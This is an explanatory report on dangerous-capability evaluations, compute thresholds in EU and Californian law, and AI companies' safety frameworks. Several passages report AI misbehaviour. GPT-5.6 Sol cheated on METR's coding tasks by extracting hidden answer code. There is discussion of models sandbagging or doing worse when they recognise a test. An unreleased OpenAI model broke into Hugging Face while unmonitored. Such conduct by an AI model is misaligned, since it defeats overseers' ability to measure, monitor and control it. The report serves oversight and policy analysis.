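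The reviewers thought that a low score on the public benchmarks was a good sign that a model added little risk, but that a high score was "highly ambiguous". Such a screen can still be useful if most models score low. But by mid-2025, leading models had nearly reached the maximum on most of these benchmarks, so the tests could no longer show which models needed an expert's attention.

Ho and Berg could say much less about the companies' private tests, because the reports left out how the tests worked. In one of Anthropic's trials, for example, people without the model scored 25%, and the company's threshold for significant extra risk was a fivefold improvement, or 125%. The report didn't explain whether a score above 100% was possible. AI Lab Watch complains more broadly that the companies' reports usually don't explain why strong results on biological and cyber tests should indicate safety.

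Ho and Berg conclude that the tests don't provide strong evidence that AI models can enable amateurs to develop biological weapons, but that they leave the danger plausible enough to justify precautions. They doubt that a laboratory trial would fully settle the question. A trial could overstate how much a model helps by giving participants equipment an attacker would struggle to obtain, or understate it because a determined attacker would work for longer than the trial lasts.

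### Why a low score can miss a dangerous model

The elicitation gap is the difference between what a model does in a test and the best a capable user could get from it. One example is the jump in GPT-4 Turbo's score on a hacking benchmark.

The number of attempts alone can make a similar difference. AI Lab Watch describes a test of AI research skills on which Google DeepMind first reported a score of about 0.15, based on one attempt per task. When the company recalculated the score to allow several attempts, it rose to about 0.72.

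Anthropic at one time planned to count a task as passed if the model succeeded at least once in ten tries. Its reasoning, which *New website analyzing AI companies' model evals* quotes, was that a model that succeeds 10% of the time can probably be improved to succeed much more often. If each try is independent, such a model will pass under the ten-try rule with probability

1 − (1 − 0.10)¹⁰ ≈ 65%,

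compared with 10% under a one-try rule.

Which rule better reflects the real danger depends on whether the user can recognise a correct answer. An attacker who asks for ten pieces of attack code can run them all and keep the one that works. A novice in a laboratory who receives ten protocols may have no way to choose among them, and each failed attempt can take days. A generous rule therefore makes more sense for hacking than for laboratory work, though a cautious developer might use it for both when the score only decides whether experts investigate further.

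Users can also get more out of a model after its release. Vaccaro and colleagues list the main ways, including practice with the model, software that lets it search or use other tools, further training on a specialised subject, and more computing power while it works out an answer. They recommend that researchers vary these conditions to find out which would take a model past a dangerous level.

A model that recognises a test may also do worse in it than it would elsewhere.

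### Why a high score can overstate the danger

Some benchmarks mainly test knowledge that an attacker could find in a textbook. Ho and Berg make this criticism of the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, whose questions often remind them of a science quiz. They also criticise ProtocolQA, a part of LAB-Bench that asks models to find errors inserted into published laboratory protocols, because an attacker could look up the correct protocol.

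Laboratory work also depends on tacit knowledge, which is hard to put into words. Some of it is physical, such as the hand movements that keep a cell culture free of contamination, and a written test can't measure whether a model has taught someone those movements. Sceptics argue that the need for this skill and for expensive equipment will keep amateurs from building a weapon, whatever a chatbot tells them.

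Ho and Berg think the argument may be overstated. Expert virologists don't seem to regard physical skill as much more important than the other obstacles, and quite a few people already have access to suitable laboratories. The trial gives some support to the first point, since more than half of the internet group grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult without a teacher. But the later tasks were much harder than expected, so the trial doesn't refute the sceptics either.

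A result can also look alarming because nobody has measured what people would achieve without the model. Vaccaro and colleagues point out that a red-teaming exercise often ends as soon as the model produces something harmful. This shows that the model will provide the information, but not whether a web search would have worked as well or whether a user could act on it. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that every uplift study include people working without AI, the AI working without people, and the two together.

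Anthropic's exercise with Claude Mythos 5.2 in late 2026 shows how much can depend on this comparison. Teams of experts used the model on difficult scientific problems, including one about viruses that infect bacteria. According to the system card, quoted by the blogger thezvi in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days. On one problem, 13 of the 16 participants believed they couldn't have finished within 16 hours without it.

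These are informed opinions about an alternative the participants didn't try, and people can misjudge how much AI helps them. In the laboratory trial, participants who used AI came to think less of its help over the weeks, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

### One model with three results

In June 2026, METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, tried to measure the software skills of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. Its measure, the 50% time horizon, is how long a person needs for tasks that the model completes half the time. The test consisted of more than 100 coding tasks that take people from a few minutes to a whole day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

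GPT-5.6 Sol often cheated. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. METR (2026) detected a higher rate of cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same supporting software. METR then calculated the model's time horizon in three ways.

| How METR counted the runs with cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
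| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | More than 270 hours | Not stated |

The upper end of the second interval is more than five years of full-time work because leaving out the runs with cheating removed all the data for several of the longest and most informative tasks.

Each method can be defended. A model that steals the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work, so METR normally counts the run as a failure. But the model might have been able to solve the task honestly, and finding the flaw in the test can take skill. Suppose a company sends any model with a time horizon above 24 hours (an invented cut-off) to its experts. GPT-5.6 Sol would go to the experts under either of the other methods but not under METR's usual one, even though all three use the same runs.

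METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It used other benchmark scores shared by OpenAI and the long-term trend in AI progress to judge that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far beyond the best existing models. From this, it also concluded that the model didn't meet OpenAI's "Critical" threshold for AI self-improvement. OpenAI's staff had to approve the post before publication, and METR cautions that the public shouldn't rely on the evaluation as formal oversight.

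### When the test itself is broken

A benchmark can also mislead because some of its tasks are faulty. OpenAI long used SWE-bench Verified, a set of software engineering problems, to track how well its models could program. It stopped in February 2026 and explained in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) that the benchmark was increasingly contaminated, meaning that its material had appeared in models' training data. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement.

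In July, OpenAI published an audit of the replacement, SWE-bench Pro. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. OpenAI considers this a safety problem as well as a technical one, because it uses measurements of its models' abilities when making decisions under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on dangerous capabilities. It warns that flawed tests can misrepresent a safety case.

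How much broken tasks distort a score depends on how they are broken. Suppose 70% of a benchmark's tasks are sound, and a model solves 90% of those. If every answer to the broken tasks is marked wrong, even correct ones, the model scores 0.70 × 0.90 = 63%. If every answer to them is marked right, it scores 63% + 30% = 93%. With a cut-off of 70%, the model would be cleared in the first case and flagged in the second.

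Faults that reject correct answers also cap the score. In this example, no model could score above 70%, however capable it was. A developer with a cut-off of 75% would never send a model to its experts, and might be reassured by the run of negative results.

### Refusals and single prompts

Many published safety scores don't measure capability. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (November 2026) defines a safety evaluation as a measure of a model's propensity to cause or contribute to harm, rather than of its specific capabilities. A model able to help build a weapon could still score well on such a test by refusing to help.

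Anthropic argues that how often a model refuses harmful requests is an incomplete measure even of its behaviour. A model that refused every question about suicide would score excellently but fail a person in crisis who needed support or a referral to human help. In biology and cybersecurity, Anthropic wants models to answer legitimate questions but withhold operational details that would help an attacker. It writes that "an appropriate response is rarely a flat refusal" (quoted in Ryan, *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading*). It therefore recommends that developers measure both how often a model complies with harmful requests and how often it refuses harmless ones.

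Single-prompt tests have a different weakness. People often extract harmful information step by step, so a model that handles the first message well may fail by the fifth. Business Standard describes the paper's example, in which a user preparing a romance scam pretends to be helping a recently widowed relative find a financially secure partner, and each question looks harmless by itself. Anthropic would have a second AI model play the user and adapt to the replies, and would fail the tested model if it responded inappropriately at any point.

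The grading method also affects a test's results. Developers often use an AI model to grade answers because it can process far more conversations than people can. Anthropic warns that such a model may miss harmful information or score longer answers higher. It may, for instance, rate an answer as safe because it contains a warning, even though dangerous instructions follow. Small design choices, such as the order of options in a multiple-choice question, can also change the result.

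Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026), published in December, follows part of this advice. It introduces a public safety index that ranks models higher if they refuse harmful requests but still answer harmless ones. The index combines four public tests with one that checks whether common tricks can get past a model's refusals. It could help a business choose a model for its customers, but it doesn't measure what a model could do for an attacker who got past those refusals. This matters most when a developer publishes a model's weights, because users can then retrain the model to stop refusing without losing its abilities.

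## Has training compute stayed a filter in the law?

A benchmark score depends on the prompts, the grading and the quality of the questions. Legislators in the European Union and the United States have mostly relied on a simpler measure, the amount of computing used to train a model. This measure still works as a filter for models above the cut-off, because crossing it leads to reports and tests but doesn't by itself stop a release. Below the cut-off, a developer's duties mostly end. The European Commission can extend them to a dangerous model below the cut-off, but California's law includes no equivalent power.

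### What training compute measures

*The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* compares training compute, the number of operations used in training, to the distance a car travels. In *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) give the example of an Nvidia A100 chip, which performs up to 312 trillion operations a second, or about 1.9 × 10²⁰ a week. At that rate, a run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 53,000 chips for a week, or 5,300 for ten weeks. Real runs need more because chips rarely work at full speed.

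A developer can also estimate the figure from the model's design. A common rule of thumb is

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens,

where parameters are the adjustable numbers inside the model and tokens are the small pieces of data it learns from. With 100 billion parameters and 15 trillion tokens, the result is 9 × 10²⁴, the same as for the invented model Heron. The developer chooses both numbers before training starts.

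People disagree about which operations to count. Heim and Koessler would count only pre-training, the long first run in which a model acquires its general abilities. They would leave out fine-tuning, the shorter training that follows, because it usually added only about 1% to the total and developers repeat it many times for a single model. The EU counts everything meant to improve a model before release, including the production of synthetic training data. California's law also counts fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by rewarding good answers), according to Orrick's *California’s Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025).

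### The argument for a first filter

Heim and Koessler argue that compute has practical advantages beyond being easy to measure. Developers can forecast it, so a regulator can learn about a model before there is anything to test. The firm that supplies the chips can confirm the amount without seeing the model's design or data. Evasion is also difficult, because a developer that uses less compute with the same methods gets a weaker model. By contrast, a developer could train a model to do badly on a particular benchmark with little effect on its other abilities.

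Training costs also rise with compute. Heim and Koessler estimated in 2024 that renting the chips would cost about $7 million for a run of 10²⁵ operations and about $70 million for one of 10²⁶. Universities and most small firms therefore fall below a high cut-off.

Compute's link with risk is weaker. Compute affects ability through a model's loss, which is the error in its predictions. Suppose the links from compute to lower loss, from lower loss to ability, and from ability to risk each had a correlation of 0.8 (an invented figure), and nothing else connected compute with risk. The correlation between compute and risk would then be 0.8³, or about 0.51. Ability can also appear suddenly while loss falls smoothly. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* describes how early versions of GPT-3 could hardly do arithmetic until training reached about 2 × 10²² operations, when their scores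 jumped.

Heim and Koessler agree with Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung that compute should be used only to select models for scrutiny and a few early precautions. A developer whose model exceeds the compute threshold would notify the regulator, test the model and assess its risks. The results would determine which safeguards the law requires, and the developer could drop the early precautions if they proved unnecessary.

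### Hooker's objection and the replies

Sara Hooker, a computer scientist, questioned in 2024 whether training compute is a good proxy for risk and warned that compute thresholds may quickly become obsolete. California Governor Gavin Newsom raised a similar doubt that year when he vetoed SB 1047, a bill with a compute threshold. He asked whether the law should depend on a model's cost and compute or on its actual risks.

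Heim and Koessler concede much of this. They call compute "a very crude proxy" for risk and expect it to become less precise, though gradually. Their main reply is that Hooker overlooks the threshold's purpose. A regulator who uses it only to choose which models to test doesn't need it to measure risk accurately.

Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* replies to Newsom that if the law assessed every model's actual risks, developers would have to run expensive tests on thousands of models that almost certainly pose no danger, and many start-ups couldn't afford it. Other cheap measures, such as the number of users, are available only after release. The article proposes testing every model above the compute threshold and restricting a model only on the basis of its test results.

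These replies deal with large harmless models better than with small dangerous ones, which remain untested. Heim and Koessler assume that models below the compute threshold are highly unlikely to cause large-scale harm. Whether that is true depends on where the threshold is set and how much capability developers can get from a given amount of compute.

### Why the same compute now buys more ability

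Better algorithms let a developer reach the same ability with fewer operations. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* cites estimates that, every nine months, these improvements are worth as much as a doubling of compute. If that pace continues, the compute needed for a fixed ability after t months is

C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/9).

The EU adopted its threshold of 10²⁵ operations in June 2024. Under this formula, by the end of 2026 a developer could use about 10²⁴ operations to match a mid-2024 model trained with 10²⁵. Heron, at 9 × 10²⁴, would be about as capable as a 2024 model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ but would still fall below the threshold. The nine-month figure is a rough average from earlier research, so the calculation shows the direction and scale of the problem but doesn't measure any current model.

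Improvements after pre-training have a similar effect. Heim and Koessler cite estimates that these can raise a model's ability as much as training it with 5 to 20 times more compute would. The EU and California count the extra operations, but that doesn't solve the problem. If fine-tuning adds 1% to Heron's total, it rises only to about 9.1 × 10²⁴, however much the model improves. Heim and Koessler suggest that regulators could allow for such future gains by setting the threshold about ten times lower.

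Reinforcement learning has also weakened one of their assumptions. They wrote before OpenAI released o1, a model trained by reinforcement learning to reason at length before answering. If developers use much more compute for this stage than the 1% that was usual for fine-tuning, a count of pre-training compute alone leaves out a growing part of what makes a model capable. Transformer acknowledges that o1 may mark a shift away from training compute as the main source of ability, and suggests counting the compute used for reinforcement learning or even inference.

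Inference compute is the compute a model uses while it answers. A small model that works on a problem for hours may do better than a large one that answers at once, and training compute doesn't measure that difference. Arnold and Bernardo (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, point out that, with equal inference compute, the model with more training compute still tends to do better. A regulator can therefore still use training compute to guess which of two models is stronger, but it is a poorer guide to how much either could do for a user who gives it more time.

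In distillation, a developer trains a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The small model can inherit much of the larger model's ability using a fraction of the operations. Arnold and Bernardo think rules against particular dangers may have to cover such models to remain effective. The EU has partly addressed this. A smaller variant of a general-purpose model still counts as general-purpose, according to Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general purpose AI models* (2025), and the Commission treats a provider's later work on a model as part of the same model's lifecycle. This covers a company's own small models more clearly than models a competitor trains on that company's outputs.

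Much of this argument is about what could happen, but Carnegie Endowment (2025) gives a real example. It reported in October that DeepSeek's latest models were below California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations. Tests by the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation indicated that the models were far more vulnerable to hijacking and jailbreaking (tricks that get past a model's refusals) than similar models from OpenAI and Anthropic. This is good evidence that training compute doesn't reflect differences in safeguards, but it doesn't show that a model below the threshold could help build a weapon.

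### What happens above the line in the EU

The AI Act places extra duties on general-purpose models "with systemic risk". Under Article 51, a model belongs to this group if it has high-impact capabilities, meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, or if the Commission decides that its capabilities or impact are equivalent. The Act treats training compute as evidence of capability and presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. The text current on 27 July 2026, reproduced on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, still has that figure.

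Article 52 requires a provider, usually the developer, to notify the European Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) advise providers to estimate their compute before the main training run and, if the estimate is below the threshold, to keep checking the total throughout the model's life. A notification must give the compute to two significant figures and explain the estimate.

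The provider then has to evaluate the model, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. Heim and Koessler thought in 2024 that this largely matched their proposal. Their reservation was that the duty to reduce risks could mean compute determines the safeguards. They wanted the codes of practice, which spell out how providers can comply, to tie specific safeguards to test results.

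The Commission has started making its own inquiries. Its enforcement powers over these models began on 2 August 2026, and on 29 August it sent its first formal requests for information. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that some requests concerned safety, security and independent evaluation, and that the recipients reportedly included developers of some of the most advanced models. If the answers are insufficient, the Commission's AI Office can run its own evaluation of a model.

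A provider can also contest the presumption. With its notification, it may argue that its model, exceptionally, doesn't present systemic risks. This makes the compute line a rebuttable presumption, a legal conclusion that stands unless the affected party proves otherwise. The Commission's guidelines make it a demanding one:

- The provider bears the burden of proof and should supply actual or forecast benchmark results.
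- Its arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question.
- Its duties continue while the Commission considers the case.
- Safeguards aren't a reason for an exemption, because the model still has the risks that they are meant to reduce.

If the Commission accepts the provider's arguments, the extra duties end when it informs the provider. The provider must notify the Commission again if the facts change substantially.

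The usual argument for an exemption is about how the model ranks against others, not whether it is dangerous. High-impact capabilities are those of the most advanced models at the time, and the Commission doesn't set a fixed level for them. In mid-2024, Heim and Koessler put the most advanced models between 10²⁵ and 10²⁶ operations and found that training compute was growing about fourfold a year. At that rate, the most advanced models at the end of 2026 would use about 30 times as much compute as in mid-2024, and a model just above 10²⁵ would be far behind them. Its provider could have a good case for an exemption even if the model were as useful to an attacker as before. The Commission could still bring the model back under the rules by a separate decision.

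It is unclear whether any provider has won such a case. *Article 52* also requires the European Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, but it does not seem to have published an official one. A widely reported decision about ChatGPT in August 2026 concerned another law, the Digital Services Act. The Irish Times' *ChatGPT faces tougher rules under EU online safety regime* (2026) reports that ChatGPT had passed that law's threshold of 45 million monthly users in the EU.

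### What the EU can do about a capable model below the line

A model trained with fewer than 10²⁵ operations can still have high-impact capabilities, and its provider then has the same duties as the provider of a model above that threshold. But the provider has to discover this for itself. According to the guidelines, only the compute figures trigger the duty to notify until the Commission sets other benchmarks or indicators. The European Commission's *General FAQ* labels the capability test the "Compute threshold condition". A company that counts its operations and finds too few has little reason to check how its model compares with the most advanced ones. The test of capability has therefore largely become a test of compute, although the law's wording hasn't changed.

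The European Commission acknowledged the gap before these duties took effect, writing in *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) that models below the threshold could also pose systemic risks through their reach, their scalability or the software around them.

The Act's main remedy is to let the Commission designate a model as posing systemic risk, either on its own initiative or after an alert from a scientific panel. The Commission must consider the criteria in Annex XIII. Mishcon de Reya's *Annex XIII* lists the first three as the number of parameters, the quality or size of the data set and the training compute. Heim and Koessler list others, including the model's capabilities, its number of end users and its reach among businesses, which the Act presumes to be high at 10,000 registered business users. The extra duties begin when the Commission informs the provider. The provider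 can ask for a reassessment after six months if it has new reasons.

A provider whose model is above the compute threshold must notify the Commission and prove any rebuttal. If a model is below the threshold, the Commission or the panel must first find out about it without a notification. It is unclear whether anyone has used either the designation or the rebuttal procedure yet.

The power also covers only general-purpose models. The Commission treats training compute above 10²³ operations as a sign that a language model is general-purpose, but the model's actual abilities can override this in either direction. A model that can do only a narrow set of tasks is outside these rules however much compute went into it, as in the Commission's example of a model of physical systems trained with 10²⁴ operations. A specialised biology model such as Heron might therefore escape designation, even if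 its specialisation is what makes it dangerous.

A compute threshold also applies to people who modify someone else's model. They become its provider only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*. If the original took 6 × 10²⁵ operations, the threshold is 2 × 10²⁵, while fine-tuning at the usual 1% would take 6 × 10²³. Apart from one small robotics model, the largest share of original compute that Heim and Koessler knew of being used for fine-tuning in 2024 was about 14%. Someone could train a published model further on dangerous material and stay far below the threshold. The original developer would keep its own duties, but the person who added the dangerous ability would have none as a provider.

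The Commission can fix some of this without a new law. Article 51 requires it to change the threshold and add benchmarks when technical progress makes this necessary. The Joint Research Centre (2025), the Commission's in-house science service, has already coordinated reports by outside experts on compute thresholds and ways to categorise models. An added benchmark could give providers of models below 10²⁵ a reason to test for capability, but the Commission would then have to deal with the problems of benchmarks.

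Whether any change to the threshold should raise or lower it is disputed. Better algorithms are a reason to lower it, since they make smaller models more capable. But computing is also getting cheaper, so more small companies will cross the threshold, which is a reason to raise it. Heim and Koessler cite a doubling every 2.1 years in operations per dollar, which would cut the cost of a 10²⁵ run from $7 million in mid-2024 to about $3 million by the end of 2026. Arnold and Bernardo warn that a single threshold can cover too many harmless models and miss dangerous ones at the same time, so moving it in either direction would fix one error and worsen the other.

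### The American thresholds

American rules have set the main line ten times higher, but have asked for less above it.

| Rule | Line | What crossing it triggers | A capable model below it |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ operations | Notification, evaluation, risk reduction, incident reports and cybersecurity | The Commission can designate it if it is general-purpose |
| US Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | 10²⁶, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government on training, security and red-team results | No reporting duty based on training compute |
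| California's SB 53 | 10²⁶ | A public transparency report, and a published safety framework if the developer's revenue exceeds $500 million | No duty based on the model's capability |

President Biden issued Executive Order 14110 in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it in 2025. It was the closest of the three to a pure filter. It required developers to tell the government what they were training, how they protected the model and what their red teams had found, but it didn't require particular safeguards. Heim and Koessler noted that the reporting still pressured companies to run tests and improve security, so as not to appear irresponsible.

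The order's second threshold, for biological models, was meant to catch specialised models that the first would miss. Heron, trained mostly on viral genomes, would have exceeded the biological threshold 90 times over while using less than a tenth of the compute set by the general one. Heim and Koessler were unsure this approach would work. Researchers know less about how compute relates to ability in specialised biological tools, and these tools need only about a hundredth of the compute that general models do, so a low threshold could cover many developers.

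California's SB 53 took effect in January 2026. Inside Global Tech's *California Governor Signs Landmark AI Safety Legislation* (2025) explains that it covers any developer that has trained, or started to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations. According to an analysis by the California State Assembly, developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a transparency report for each model they release and a framework for managing catastrophic risks, defined as those that would cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. Developers that cross only the compute threshold must publish a less detailed report. The law sets no particular standard for either document, but developers must explain whether and how they assess and reduce the risks.

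Crossing California's line therefore doesn't count as a finding that a model is dangerous, and the developer of a harmless model above the line just has some paperwork to do. But a company's duties to the public depend on training compute and revenue, neither of which measures danger. A developer with revenue of $400 million that trains a model above 10²⁶ operations has to file only the lighter report, even if the model is as dangerous as a larger company's. Another developer that reaches the same ability with 9 × 10²⁵ operations has no duties under these rules, whatever its revenue. The Carnegie Endowment reported that outside analysts thought only a few models had crossed the line by October 2025, including some from OpenAI and xAI, though other large developers were likely to follow soon.

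SB 1047, the bill that Newsom vetoed, might have left a smaller gap. According to Transformer, some versions also covered models with abilities similar to those of models above the compute line. Transformer calls this "a bit of a fudge", since a developer would find it harder to know whether the law applied. But it would have given a company with an efficient, highly capable model a reason to check whether it was covered. Arnold and Bernardo point out a different weakness in the final version, which had no procedure for updating its thresholds apart from an adjustment for inflation.

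SB 53 has a procedure for updating its compute threshold, but it is slower than the EU's. From January 2027, the California Department of Technology must advise the legislature every year on whether and how to update the law's definitions. The department can't change the threshold itself, so a capable model below it isn't covered until the legislature acts.

California's law inspired similar frameworks in New York's RAISE Act and Illinois' SB 315, according to *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report. If a state adopts California's compute threshold without a way to designate models below it, its law will have the same gap.

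The gap also limits what California can learn. Singer and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to produce evidence about AI risks for later policy, by having companies disclose their practices and government bodies check their claims. Those disclosures come from developers above the compute threshold. To decide whether the threshold is too high, the Department of Technology will need to know what models just below it can do. It will have to rely on voluntary reports and outside tests for that, such as the federal government's tests of DeepSeek.

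## What do AI companies' own policies let a screening result decide?

California requires large developers to publish a safety framework, but each developer decides what its own test results mean. OpenAI and Microsoft let a low score end the inquiry into a model, as Anthropic did until 2026. A high score usually leads to more tests or safeguards, so it seldom counts as final proof of danger. xAI let a screening result decide the most. From August 2025 until June 2026, it used a benchmark score as its criterion for accepting one kind of risk when releasing a model.

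The table compares OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (February 2026), and two xAI policies published ten months apart (xAI, 2025; xAI, 2026). It also includes Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* as it stood from October 2024 to February 2026, and the February 2025 version of Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*.

| Policy | Screen | What a negative permits | What a positive requires | Is a full assessment mandatory? | Who decides |
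|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Automated tests with indicative thresholds | An advisory group may recommend no further action | Safeguards, or deeper tests if the group wants more evidence | No | The chief executive or a delegate; the board can reverse the decision |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | Benchmarks of general ability | No deeper assessment, but a repeat of the screen within six months | A deeper assessment | Yes, after a positive | Executive officers or their delegates, under the 2025 version |
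| xAI, August 2025 | Rate of lying on MASK; rate of answering restricted questions | Release, as far as these risks are concerned | Lower rates before release | Not as a result of these scores | xAI, with designated "risk owners" |
| xAI, June 2026 | Various evaluations, with no numerical cut-off | Release only if all the evidence shows acceptable risk | More safeguards, limited access or another assessment | Yes, at least once a year | xAI; the policy names no deciding body |
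| Anthropic, 2024 to 2026 | Comparison with the last fully assessed model | No further testing | A comprehensive assessment | Yes, after a positive | The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer |
| Google DeepMind, February 2025 | Early-warning tests with alert thresholds | Waiting for the next round of tests | An analysis of how close the model is to danger, and a response plan | Yes, after an alert | Internal safety councils |

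### What a low score permits at OpenAI

OpenAI's policy covers biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Each area has two capability thresholds, "High" and "Critical". In biology, a model reaches High if it gives people with basic technical training meaningful help, beyond what the tools of 2021 offered, towards creating a known threat. OpenAI must then have adequate safeguards before it releases the model. At Critical, OpenAI also needs safeguards during development, and it must halt further development until it has specified those safeguards.

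OpenAI has two kinds of test to find out whether a model has reached a capability threshold. "Scalable Evaluations" are automated tests that measure proxies for the dangerous ability. For each one, OpenAI sets an indicative threshold, a score it chooses in advance as a sign that the model may have reached the capability threshold. "Deep Dives" check the automated results and can include expert red-teaming, laboratory studies and assessments by independent evaluators. OpenAI says it needs tests that can keep up, with periodic deeper checks on whether they are valid, because it now releases better models more often.

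Every model the policy covers goes through the automated tests. Staff compile the results in a report for the Safety Advisory Group, an internal group of OpenAI leaders. The group can decide that the model has crossed a capability threshold and recommend safeguards, or it can ask for a Deep Dive. If the scores are below their indicative thresholds, section 3.3 also allows the group to conclude that the model lacks High or Critical capability and to recommend "no further action".

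The policy also excludes some models before this stage. It applies only to releases that could plausibly reach a threshold whose risks OpenAI hasn't already addressed. It covers every major model OpenAI plans to release, but covers an incremental update or a distilled model only if its capability has risen unexpectedly. Someone therefore has to test the update or distilled model, or at least compare it with its predecessor, to find out whether the policy requires testing.

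### Using a lower bound as a ceiling

In the same policy, OpenAI warns against the inference that section 3.3 permits. It regards any one-time effort to elicit a model's abilities as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling" on what may emerge in real use. A low score therefore shows that the model can do at least that much. To conclude that the model lacks High capability, the advisory group also needs to know that it can't do much more.

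The two provisions are compatible if OpenAI sets its indicative thresholds low enough to allow for later gains. The invented model Heron scored 64% on a biology benchmark and would have scored 78% once users had connected it to a search tool and a set of protocols. Suppose that the weakest dangerous model would score 75% with such tools, and that the tools add 14 points to any model's score. The cut-off for a test without tools should then be at most

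75 − 14 = 61%.

With a lower cut-off, Heron's score of 64% would send it to the virologists, but with the company's actual cut-off of 70%, the same score clears it. OpenAI says in its policy that it takes this uncertainty into account, but it doesn't give the size of the margin or an indicative threshold for any test. Readers therefore can't tell from the policy whether a negative result is as strong as section 3.3 requires.

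OpenAI does try to reduce the margin. It tests models at their highest settings, with the best supporting software available, and in versions that almost never refuse. If it plans to publish a model's weights, it may also train the model further before testing, since attackers could do the same. It promises to watch for new elicitation methods and reassess its tests when necessary. These measures help most against gains that evaluators can foresee, but Heron's users combined ordinary tools in a way that nobody at the company had tried.

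OpenAI's policy suggests using an upper bound only for sandbagging. If a model can deliberately underperform, OpenAI proposes either elicitation that overcomes this or a conservative upper estimate of how the model would have scored. It lists this as a potential response in an area still under research, so it isn't yet a general rule for interpreting low scores.

Under the policy, OpenAI also aims for tests with "high precision and high recall", also known as positive predictive value and sensitivity. Precision changes with the share of models that are dangerous, so OpenAI can't measure a test's precision once and rely on that figure for later generations of models.

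The word "may" in section 3.3 means the advisory group can clear a low-scoring model but isn't obliged to. The policy calls for a holistic judgement of all the evidence, including how sound the tests were. A careful group could send every borderline model to a Deep Dive, but the policy also allows a hurried group to clear a model that scored a point below each threshold.

### Who has the last word at OpenAI

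The advisory group can also skip the Deep Dive after a high score and recommend safeguards immediately. This is often sensible, because the safeguards can protect the public while experts look for better evidence. OpenAI can start work on them before formally deciding that a model has crossed a threshold. But because the policy doesn't require a Deep Dive after a high score, OpenAI could keep a model at High indefinitely without anyone finding out whether it belonged there.

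The advisory group makes recommendations, but the chief executive or a designee makes the final decision and can do so without the group's participation. OpenAI's leadership also appoints the group's chair and its members, who serve one-year terms. The board's Safety and Security Committee can review a decision, and the board can reverse it. Outside evaluators take part if OpenAI thinks a release deserves deeper testing and if they are available, so a negative screen can also keep independent experts from testing a model.

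OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026 to meet Californian and European requirements, explains the logic more explicitly. Some evaluations can help rule out that a model has reached a threshold, but a model's success on them doesn't establish that it has. According to the document, OpenAI has also treated models as having crossed a threshold as a precaution when it couldn't rule this out, even without direct evidence.

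The newer document commits OpenAI to considering additional evidence, such as expert red-teaming, when judging whether a model has reached a threshold. Its passage on accepting risks doesn't repeat the option of taking no further action after low scores. OpenAI must also record why it considers a model's risks acceptable and under what foreseeable conditions that justification might fail. Heron's record could have specified that the clearance would lapse if users gave the model a search tool. But the new document doesn't replace the old one. In announcing it, OpenAI (2026) said the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks, so section 3.3 still applied.

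### Has OpenAI's promised rewrite appeared?

On 18 August 2026 OpenAI announced that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework. The company said that most of the document dated from December 2023 and no longer fitted its systems (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*). One of OpenAI's unreleased models had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face during testing. OpenAI had not been monitoring that model because, according to its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, the company had underestimated what the model could do.

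OpenAI then made continuous monitoring mandatory for reinforcement learning on every model "at Sol capability and above", meaning GPT-5.6 Sol. Constantin estimates that this takes about 20% more computing power. The rule removes some discretion, but someone still has to judge whether a new model is as capable as Sol, and if they underestimate it, the model would again go unmonitored.

OpenAI does not seem to have published a new version of its framework by the start of December 2026. *Path to Astra* still applied the existing framework when OpenAI placed its model Astra at the Critical level for cybersecurity on 1 September. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* said that the company was working on a framework to codify its newer practices. The company's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November, describes several of those practices in detail but doesn't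 announce a replacement.

OpenAI's current practices give a low score less weight than its published framework does. A model now needs a safety review to move from research to use by OpenAI's staff, and another before its public release. OpenAI also believes that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before they continue any frontier reinforcement learning run, ideally a safety case, which it calls an "aspirational north star". A developer that has to argue for a model's safety can still cite a low score, but it also has to explain why the score supports that conclusion. OpenAI has not yet written this into its framework, so the published rule is still the one from April 2025.

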